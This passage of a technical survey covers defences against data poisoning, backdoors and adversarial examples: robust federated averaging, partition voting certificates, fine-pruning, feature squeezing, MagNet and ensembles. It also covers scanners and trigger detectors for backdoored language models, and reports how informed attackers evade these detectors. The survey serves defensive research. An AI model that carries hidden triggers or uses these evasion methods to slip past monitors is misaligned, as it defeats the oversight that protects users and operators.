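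Their remedy, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, before applying the median or Krum. If the server expects no attackers, each of the 101 numbers becomes the average of all 101, and the median of those is the correct mean. Karimireddy and colleagues instead put the updates into random groups, or buckets, and average each group first. This makes the inputs more alike, but one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. If 20 participants are split into ten buckets of two, two attackers (10% of participants) can contaminate two buckets (20%). In their analysis, Krum with bucketing tolerates less than a quarter of participants being malicious, and the median with bucketing tolerates less than half. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that both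 remedies add computation and can reduce the share of attackers a rule withstands.

Mixing can't remove the problem entirely. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the share of attackers multiplied by the spread of the honest participants' updates. A server can't determine whether an unusual update came from an attacker or from a hospital with unusual patients.

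Against weaker attacks, plain averaging can even work better than a robust rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, considered attackers who mislabel their own data but otherwise follow the procedure. Wrong labels can distort an update only by a limited amount, so these attackers don't have complete control of the mean. They proved that when honest participants' data differ enough, the mean has a smaller worst-case error than several leading robust rules. This is consistent with the experiment with 40 machines, where the attackers also used wrong labels, because every machine there held a random sample of the same digits. The right rule depends on how much honest participants' data differ, which a server that never sees the data can't easily measure.

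### A test on hospital data

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. Each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. Krum can't tolerate any attackers with four hospitals, but can tolerate one with six. Bulyan, a more elaborate rule based on Krum, needs at least seven hospitals to tolerate one attacker.

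Hospitals also have very different numbers of patients, and giving the larger ones more weight can let a single hospital determine the result. In one dataset of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data. A median weighted by the amount of data then always returns that centre's update, and the other five have no effect. When this centre was the attacker, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under the rules that depended on the weights.

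Without weights, the attack itself reduced the score by only 2.3 to 3.8 points. Malkani isolated this effect by also training the model without the large centre, which showed that losing the centre's honest data accounted for another 7.5 to 10.4 points. A robust rule can't recover that second loss, because suppressing a hospital's bad contribution doesn't replace the honest one it would have made.

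Most of the unweighted robust rules also gave less influence to whichever hospital had the most unusual updates, even if it was honest. In the heart disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, with 6% of the training records. These rules don't flag anything, so the hospital wouldn't be told. The study used simple linear models and simulated attacks, so the exact losses may not carry over to larger networks, but the limits on the number of participants and the problem with weighting follow from arithmetic.

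### Voting among models trained on separate data

Robust averages protect the training process as a whole, but they don't guarantee any particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a guarantee when one organisation holds all the training data. The method, DPA, assigns each training example to one of $k$ subsets using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the example into a number. For photographs, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the subset. They train a separate classifier on each subset, and the classifiers vote on every new photograph.

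The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the program assigned examples to subsets in rotation, inserting one at the front would move all the others and change every subset. Training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts each subset and fixes the random choices. An unchanged subset then always produces the same classifier.

Suppose 100 classifiers are shown a photograph of a stop sign, and 70 vote "stop", 20 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote for other signs. An attacker who alters one subset can change at most one vote. The most damaging change turns a vote for "stop" into a vote for "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 50 by two. If the attacker alters 24 subsets, "stop" still wins, at worst by 46 votes to 44. Altering a 25th could tie the vote at 45 each, and the result would then depend on the rule for breaking ties.

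In general, if the winning class has $n_c$ votes and its closest rival has $n_{c'}$, the number of altered subsets the winner is certain to survive is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_{c'} - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, $r$ is 24 or 25.

Adding or removing a training example alters one subset, but changing an example can alter two, because the new version may hash to a different subset. Levine and Feizi therefore count a change as one removal and one addition, so a certificate of 24 covers 24 additions or removals but only 12 changed examples.

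The defender can calculate the certificate from the training set it has, even if that set is poisoned. If the poisoned set differs from the clean one by at most 24 additions and removals, the classifiers trained on clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may be wrong, as with randomised smoothing.

The certificate can also cover backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires a trigger that wouldn't fool the classifiers if their training data were clean. The classifiers then vote on the photograph containing the trigger, and the same calculation applies.

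### What the certificate costs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of additions or removals at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Subsets | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or removals survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
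| Digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

For CIFAR-10, these guarantees are weak and come with a large loss of accuracy. Nine images are about 0.02% of the training set, and accuracy is 70.16%, compared with 95.2% for Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, although that network had a different design. Using more subsets raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of subsets, but leaves each classifier with less data. This was worthwhile on the digits because a classifier can learn something from only 20 images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 subsets to 250 lowered both accuracy and the certificate.

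The computation required is more manageable. Training 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers one after another took about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, and engineers can train them in parallel. But the system has to store all 50 and run each one on every new photograph.

The certified figures are also somewhat pessimistic, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

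Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. All the classifiers then share visual features learned from the whole collection of images without labels, and only the labels are divided into subsets. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, and it was guaranteed to stay correct on half of the test images despite 392 changed labels. On traffic signs, the equivalent figures were 95.80% and 176 with 400 subsets. The guarantee assumes that the images are clean, because a single altered image could affect the shared features and therefore every classifier's vote.

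Later methods use the data more efficiently. Bagging, which draws each classifier's training examples at random from the whole training set, gives certificates that hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps the guarantee certain and uses each example to train several classifiers. Each classifier gets more training data, but one bad example can affect several votes, so the method assigns examples in a fixed pattern that limits the overlap.

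There may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, and if their classifiers learn from as few examples as possible, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from classifiers that need less data, as in the version that shares features. This is still a conjecture, however, and a constant factor could matter a great deal when the current guarantee is nine images.

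### Cleaning a finished model without finding the backdoor

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't retrain it from scratch with a robust method, because the training data aren't available. If they have some clean examples, they can try to remove a backdoor in two ways, neither of which determines whether the model has one. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on the clean examples in the hope that the backdoor fades. They can also prune it by running the clean examples through the network and removing the neurons that hardly respond, since those neurons may serve only to recognise the trigger.

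*Fine-Pruning* (2018) combined the two methods by pruning first and then fine-tuning. This eliminated the attack in most cases where the backdoor was designed to produce one particular wrong answer. It was less effective on a traffic-sign classifier whose backdoor was meant to cause any mistake, where the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 29%. The paper also tested the defense against a backdoor designed to withstand pruning, and the success rate fell from 90% to 37%.

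Pruning fails when the backdoor uses the neurons that process ordinary photographs, because removing those neurons would damage the classifier. Fine-tuning can still change them, so combining the two methods works better than pruning alone. Against the attacker who expected pruning, however, fine-tuning alone worked as well as the combination.

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because clean examples contain little information about it. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters to reduce errors, and a well-made backdoored model makes few errors on clean photographs. The stop signs in the clean set have no stickers, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct the model's misreading of signs with stickers, and any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of other changes. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate causes larger changes, but it also risks damaging what the model has learned correctly,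 especially if the clean set is small.

Accuracy on clean data can't show whether the cleaning worked, because it was high before the cleaning started. In an experiment, researchers know the trigger and can test whether it still works. An engineer with a downloaded model can't run that test without knowing the trigger, and these methods don't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. However, theorists have proved that some kinds of backdoor can be removed without detecting them.

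### Backdoors in joint training, and language models

Robust averages have a similar weakness, because their theorems limit the error of the model as a whole, which a backdoor barely affects. Wei and Liu describe an attack in which each malicious participant holds only part of the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis and say that defending against them is an open problem when participants' data differ. A participant with rare but genuine data and one planting a backdoor may both send updates that look unusual for a few kinds of input and normal for the rest.

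The voting certificate is difficult to use for language models, even in principle. Developers usually pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. They could divide the fine-tuning examples into 50 subsets, tune a copy of the model on each, and have the copies vote on whether a message is spam. This would give a certificate against poisoned fine-tuning examples but not against poisoned pretraining text, because all 50 copies start from the same pretrained model and one poisoned document could change every vote. To cover the pretraining text, a developer would have to pretrain 50 models, each on a fiftieth of it.

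Open-ended answers are even harder to certify because two sound models will rarely write the same paragraph. The votes would be scattered, and no paragraph would have a lead to certify. The models could vote on one word at a time, but the certificate for a whole answer would then be only as strong as the one for its most closely contested word. None of the certificates described above was designed for open-ended text.

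## What can a detector achieve when nothing repairs the fault?

Without a repair step, a detector can only keep people from relying on a wrong answer or deploying a bad model. Detectors that check single inputs have a poor record against attackers who know how the detector works, and most of their alarms are false when attacks are rare. Scanners that test a whole model for a backdoor had some very good results in 2026, but mainly on the kinds of backdoor their developers expected.

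### What can follow an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base. The drone has somewhere safe to go, unlike a car in the middle of a junction. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) calls a "don't know" option essential for authentication, such as deciding who may enter a building. An employee wrongly turned away can ring the front desk, whereas letting in an impostor may do lasting damage.

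A person can also review the flagged inputs. People nearly always recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, so the reviewer can supply the label that the detector couldn't. This works for a few hundred photographs a day, but not when a car has two seconds to brake.

If the detector flags a whole model, the usual response is not to deploy it. The organisation loses little if a similar model is available from someone else, but a great deal if it has spent months adapting this one.

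The last response is to investigate. The operator of an online classifier can trace flagged inputs to an account and block it. In joint training, Wei and Liu suggest that the server test the shared model at regular checkpoints, so that the operator notices a collapse in accuracy early. The test doesn't show which participants are responsible, but the operator can start giving participants trust scores and use the scores to choose who takes part in later training.

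### Low confidence as a warning

The cheapest detector uses a number that the classifier calculates anyway. A classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence in its answer is the largest probability it assigns to any class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging any input for which this confidence is low.

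The confidence is misleading if taken literally. Softmax is exponential, so modest differences in the raw scores produce near-certainty. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and raising the top score from 5 to 7 raises its probability to 99.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of random noise.

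But confidence still tends to be higher for correct answers than for mistakes, and a detector needs only that difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured it with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. A coin toss scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The AUROC was 97% on the digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on a similar collection with 100 classes. Confidence also separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. Confidence worked much less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. The AUROC was 61% for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts.

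*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't present it as a defence against evasion, and it isn't much of one. An attacker who can choose the classifier's answer can usually choose its confidence too, so an altered stop sign classified as "speed limit" with 99% confidence raises no alarm.

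### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing tests whether the model's answer changes when the image is simplified. Xu and colleagues used a few simple operations, called squeezers. One reduces the number of brightness levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A photograph of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign afterwards, but the attacker's fine pattern may be gone.

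The detector runs the classifier on the original image $x$ and on each squeezed copy $q_j(x)$. It then compares the lists of class probabilities, written $g$, and keeps the largest difference:

$$s(x) = \max_j \, \|g(x) - g(q_j(x))\|_1$$

The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the probabilities for "speed limit", "stop" and "other" are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the original and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on a squeezed copy. The differences are 0.80, 0.80 and 0, so the score is 1.6. On a clean photograph, the probabilities might each change by 0.02 or 0.03, which would give a score below 0.1.

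Xu and colleagues used clean images to set the threshold, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. This step required no examples of attacks, which is an advantage because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. They then tested the detector on other images.

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
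| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The threshold for digits is tiny because the images are already almost black and white, so squeezing hardly changes them. On colour photographs, squeezing disturbs many clean images too, so the threshold has to be much higher.

These were good results for a method that needs so little computation. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), had reported 87.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks then known. Oddly, the method did worst against one of the oldest and crudest attacks, flagging only 21% of its examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack makes larger changes than squeezing can remove. The detection rate also depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed. When they lowered the false-positive rate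 on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detector flagged 61.88% of successful attacks. In all of these tests, the attacker didn't know that the detector existed.

### Attackers who know the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested squeezing against attackers who knew about it. They drew 100 random images from a set of handwritten digits and 100 from CIFAR-10, and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. For every image they kept, they found an altered version that the classifier got wrong and the detector did not flag.

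On CIFAR-10, the detector gave the altered images an average score of 0.168 and the clean originals 0.225. It rated the altered images as cleaner on average, so a lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The detector forced the attacker to make bigger changes, with an average $L_2$ length of 0.601 instead of 0.214, but they were still too small for people to notice.

Xu and colleagues responded with their own tests. The threshold that He and colleagues had used, 0.3076, came from an earlier version of the method and was about a hundred times looser than the final one for digits. With the stricter threshold, the attack succeeded on 68% of the digits, and many of the altered images were visibly damaged. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, it succeeded on 1%. Randomly varying the squeezer reduced the success rate from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose to 46.5%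 once the attacker prepared for the randomness.

This is a fair defence of squeezing on handwritten digits. But Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the test on colour photographs, where He's result was most damaging, because they lacked a suitable version of one of the filters. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger attacks easily got past the combined detector with minimal visible distortion.

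Detectors other than squeezing have also proved weak. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them and just used a better attack. One had reportedly caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms, but on images of digits it caught 62% of the better attacks and falsely flagged 37% of clean images.

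Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One method trained the classifier with an eleventh class for manipulated digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it and none by someone who knew about it, although the informed attacker had to make changes about 10% larger.

The best of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded 98% of the time, but needed changes five times as large, which were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

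He et al. combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately. Their system raised an alarm if any one of the three did. The average change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was again too small to see. Images made to get past one detector also got past another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Miller and colleagues object that these tests assume too much. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of the detector. The objection is reasonable for a company that keeps its defences secret, but the secrecy has to cover the type of detector as well as its settings. Carlini and Wagner gave one attacker only a separately trained copy of the system with random switching, and 90% of the altered digits made on the copy also fooled the original. When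 the changes were 15% larger, 98% did.

### A thousand attacks in a million inputs

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if nobody tries to evade the detector, as in the earlier example of a million photographs. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are manipulated, ten times as many as in that example, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 950 of the manipulated inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

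If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are manipulated, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Catching every attack would barely help, since 1,000 right alarms out of 50,950 is still only 2.0%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help enormously, because about half the alarms would then be right. This is one reason why Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, rather than its overall accuracy.

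An analyst who spends one minute on each of the 50,900 alarms needs 848 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and will still not see the 50 attacks that the detector missed. If the system instead abstains on every alarm, it withholds about 53 good answers for every bad one. That would ruin a photo-sorting service but might be acceptable at the door of a bank vault, where a guard can check the papers of anyone turned away.

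Published results tend to hide the problem because researchers usually test on equal numbers of clean and manipulated inputs. On such a set, 95% of this detector's alarms would be right. AUROC hides it too, since it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a second measure, roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over all thresholds. Their digit classifier misclassified 1.69% of images. The AUROC for spotting those mistakes was 97%, but the second measure was only 48%.

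An alarm still raises the chance that an input was manipulated from one in 1,000 to about one in 54, or 1.9%. A second detector with the same error rates could then check only the flagged inputs. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 27% of the inputs that both flagged would be manipulated, and a third such check would raise this to 87%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the next detector may well misclassify the same images as the first, as He and colleagues found with their three detectors.

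### Scanning a whole model for a backdoor

A scanner instead checks whether a model contains a backdoor. Rare attacks are less of a problem for scanners because there are far fewer models than inputs to check. If one of 100 models has a backdoor, a scanner with the same error rates would wrongly flag about five models and probably catch the backdoored one, and an engineer could examine all six.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so a scanner has to measure something that differs between backdoored and clean models without using the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for image classifiers, searched for a small patch that would make the model assign every image to the same class.

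Another method, DistScan, looks for backdoors in object detectors, the models that draw labelled boxes around cars or people in a picture. These models first propose many overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates. DistScan, described in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), examines how the proposed boxes are distributed among the classes before the model discards any. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 100% accuracy in most of the settings tested, but it did less well on a dataset with many similar-looking classes.

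An older method in the same tests had an AUROC of 0.91 in one setting and 0.00 in another. An AUROC of zero means that the method rated every clean model as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Reversing the scale would have raised the AUROC to 1.00 in that setting but lowered it to 0.09 in the first, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether high or low scores indicate a backdoor.

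*TokenScanner* (2026) scans the whole vocabulary of an adapter, a small add-on that people download to change an image generator's style. Many words close to the trigger in meaning or spelling also set off the backdoor, so a scanner can detect it by finding those words, even if it misses the exact trigger.

Language models are harder to scan because the trigger can be a phrase of any length, so it is impossible to try them all. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose parameters are public. The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these strings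 by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the internal weights that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The scanner works without retraining the model or knowing the trigger or hidden behaviour in advance.

In one test on six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It comes with no guarantee and is mainly suited to fixed triggers. A trigger is also easier to find when inputs that nearly match it set off the same behaviour, but an attacker could train the model not to respond to them.

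A later experiment casts doubt on the memorisation step for less rigid triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wasn't obsessive enough to set the backdoor off. The experiment tested only free sampling, not the whole scanner. Its trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed string, but real attackers can choose that kind of trigger too.

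AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* points out that the method detects backdoors but doesn't repair them, so the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. The method also needs the model's parameters, so customers who can only query a company's model over the internet can't use it. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, initially concentrated on detection in whole models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it put more emphasis on mitigation in its later stages.

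### Catching the trigger as it arrives

If a scan finds nothing, or the owner deploys the model anyway, a detector can still check each prompt. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for language model adapters by looking for spikes in the adapter's internal activity. In a test, it rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. An older filter, ONION, rejected 72.10% and accepted 94.39%.

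LoRAScan's result is excellent, but it implies a false-positive rate of 3.41%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about 2.8% of LoRAScan's alarms would be correct.

How well other detectors of this kind work depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. ConfGuard did well when the backdoor made the model refuse requests, but poorly when it made the model comply with harmful requests or write negative reviews. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, which the model produces with unusually high confidence. ConfGuard treats high confidence as a warning sign, the opposite of Hendrycks and Gimpel's rule. Another detector, BEAT, relies on the trigger changing how readily the model refuses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on backdoors that changed a classification instead, and it failed because there was no such change to measure.

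A detector can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that the hidden behaviour is about to start. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple linear detectors that did this with an AUROC above 99% in deliberately backdoored models, even when the detectors were built without using the trigger. It also warns that the signal may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known detector.

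Even a nearly perfect signal may not show what to repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German when they receive a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts containing the trigger almost without error, but these features did not necessarily control the switch.

### When catching some attacks is enough

A detector that misses some attacks is most useful when each attack does limited damage on its own. If forged cheques cost a bank similar amounts, stopping 85% of them prevents about 85% of the loss. The detector is much less useful when the attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Suppose every altered photograph would fool the classifier and the detector misses 15.47% of them, as feature squeezing did on CIFAR-10. If the detector's errors are independent, an attacker who sends ten photographs has an 81% chance of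 getting at least one through.

Blocking the attacker's account at the first alarm would reduce the chance of getting any photograph through to about 15%, because an alarm on the first photograph would end the attempt. On average, an attacker would get about 0.18 photographs through per account.

But blocking people this quickly isn't practical. With a false-positive rate of 4.93%, an honest customer who sends ten clean photographs has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

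Counting the alarms from each account works better than relying on a single alarm, which proves nothing by itself. Attackers often fail many times before they find an alteration that works, and Xu and colleagues point out that an operator can learn from these failures. On CIFAR-10, their detector flagged 22.22% of the altered images that had failed to fool the classifier. At that rate, 100 failed attempts from one account would cause about 22 alarms, compared with about five for 100 clean photographs, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

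This helps only if the attacker experiments on the operator's system. An attacker with good copies of the classifier and the detector can test images on those copies and send only one that gets past both.

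## How is a flagged input turned into a correct answer?

Turning a flagged input into an answer can take several steps. For the stop sign with stickers, a detector flags the photograph, another program locates and masks the stickers, and the classifier labels what remains. Some systems skip the locating step and clean the whole image, because an attack that changes every pixel slightly leaves no particular region to mask.

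Wei and Liu's ensemble and MagNet both combine detection with repair for images, but neither uses the detection result to guide the repair. Defences for language models come closer to detect-then-repair, because software can remove a planted instruction from a document and keep the rest.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built their defence from autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output. These autoencoders train only on clean images, so they tend to copy normal images well and unusual ones badly. The detector measures the difference between an image $x$ and its copy $ae(x)$,

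$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p,$$

and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on clean images, as with feature squeezing. Some altered images copy well, so another detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its copy. MagNet rejects an image if any of its detectors raises an alarm.

If none of MagNet's detectors rejects the image, it goes through the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, and the classifier receives only the reformed copy. A slightly altered stop sign still resembles normal stop signs, so the copy should be closer to a normal one. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, MagNet would reform and classify a clean photograph with a copying error of 0.01 and a faintly altered one with an error of 0.03, but reject a heavily altered one with an error of 0.12.

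MagNet therefore repairs the images it doesn't flag and gives no answer for those it does flag. It fits detect-then-repair better than the flag-only group where Wei and Liu's survey places it, although "detect or repair" would be more accurate. When Wei and Liu tested MagNet in 2020, they also gave it no credit for corrected answers.

Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an altered image if it either rejects the image or labels it correctly. By this measure, accuracy on handwritten digits was above 99% for nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The score can be high even when few images are repaired. If the detectors stopped 90 of 100 altered signs and the reformer corrected eight of the other ten, the score would be 98%, but the car would receive only eight correct labels.

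MagNet's accuracy fell to zero against an attacker who knew its parameters. Meng and Chen thought such attacks were very hard to prevent, so they trained several different autoencoders and had the system pick among them at random. Accuracy rose to 80% against an attacker who knew the design but not the parameters.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated this version too. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would get past all of them:

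$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\left(R_j(x')\right) + d\sum_j \max\left(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\right)$$

Here $R_j(x')$ is the image after reformer $j$, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives that image the label the attacker wants. The last term is zero when every detector's score $D_j$ is below its threshold $\tau_j$. The numbers $c$ and $d$ set the balance between fooling the system and keeping the change small.

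The resulting images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never seen. The attack succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The attackers had to make larger changes to defeat MagNet, with an average $L_2$ length of 2.25 instead of 1.64 on digits and 0.45 instead of 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

Even an attacker who doesn't know about MagNet may do fairly well against it with alterations that keep the $L_1$ distance small. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against such attacks, and *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines this weakness.

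A repair can also make an image worse. Carlini and Wagner tested APE-GAN, a similar defence that reconstructs images with a different kind of network. The images altered by the attack had an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and reconstruction increased this to 5.8. It also made faint lines added by the attack more visible.

### Wei and Liu's ensemble

Wei and Liu's system, XEnsemble, uses several models to classify several cleaned copies of the same image. If the models agree, it returns their answer; otherwise it raises an alarm.

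For CIFAR-10, the system makes three copies of each photograph. It applies a median filter to one, rotates another by 12 degrees, and smooths the third by averaging small patches with similar patches nearby. The protected classifier and three other models each classify all three copies, giving twelve predictions. If eight are "stop", three are "speed limit" and one is "yield", the system answers "stop". With a split of five, four and three, it would issue a warning. The actual rule also depends on the models' confidence and how far apart their lists of probabilities are.

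A vote helps only if the models make different mistakes. In one example, the system received a photograph of a mobile phone, which belongs to none of the ten classes. Two of the three supporting models in a randomly chosen team labelled it a dog, so the system output "dog". A more varied team disagreed and flagged the photograph.

To choose such teams, Wei and Liu used the kappa statistic, which measures how often two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

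$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models agree on 55% of images and chance alone would produce 10%, kappa is 0.5. A lower kappa means more varied predictions. Only models with good accuracy on clean images were considered, since a bad classifier would also disagree with the others.

Tests of the system covered eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, with 100 images per attack. The table gives the results for the most varied team, including the image-cleaning step.

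| Images | Correct answer | Flagged | Wrong answer without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over 11 attacks | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, fastest attack | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| ImageNet, average over 9 attacks | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89% | 6% | 6% |
| ImageNet, clean | 72% | 18% | 11% |

Without protection, the classifiers labelled fewer than 4% of the altered images correctly on average. The system therefore repaired most of the damage from these attacks, but the attackers didn't know about the defence. The 78% figure also includes some images that needed no repair, because the unprotected classifier had already labelled 15 of those 100 correctly.

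Wei and Liu report that the ensemble can improve accuracy on clean images, but they count flagged images as successes even though the system gives no answer for them. Without the cleaning step, their reported accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet consists of 67.0% correct answers and 13.5% flags, while the unprotected classifier answered 69.5% correctly. Adding the cleaning step raised the share of correct answers to 71.5%, slightly more than the unprotected classifier. On CIFAR-10, the full system answered about 89% correctly, compared with 94.8% for the classifier alone. Some of the flags on clean images probably prevented mistakes.

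Wei and Liu also tested attackers who knew more, this time without the cleaning step. When the attacker knew the protected classifier and two of the five supporting models, the system corrected or flagged 84.2% of altered images if it chose a new team for every image, and 60.5% if it kept the same team. When the attacker knew all the models, the system corrected or flagged none, even with random teams. One of these attacks took about 12 seconds per image.

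They suggest the cleaning step would make such attacks harder, partly because attackers can't calculate gradients through many of the filters. This argument is weak because the BPDA attack only needs to approximate those gradients, and its approximation works well for light smoothing.

All the results for XEnsemble appear to come from Wei and Liu, and nobody else seems to have tested the complete system. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a closely related design but doesn't independently confirm the results.

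### Removing planted instructions from a document

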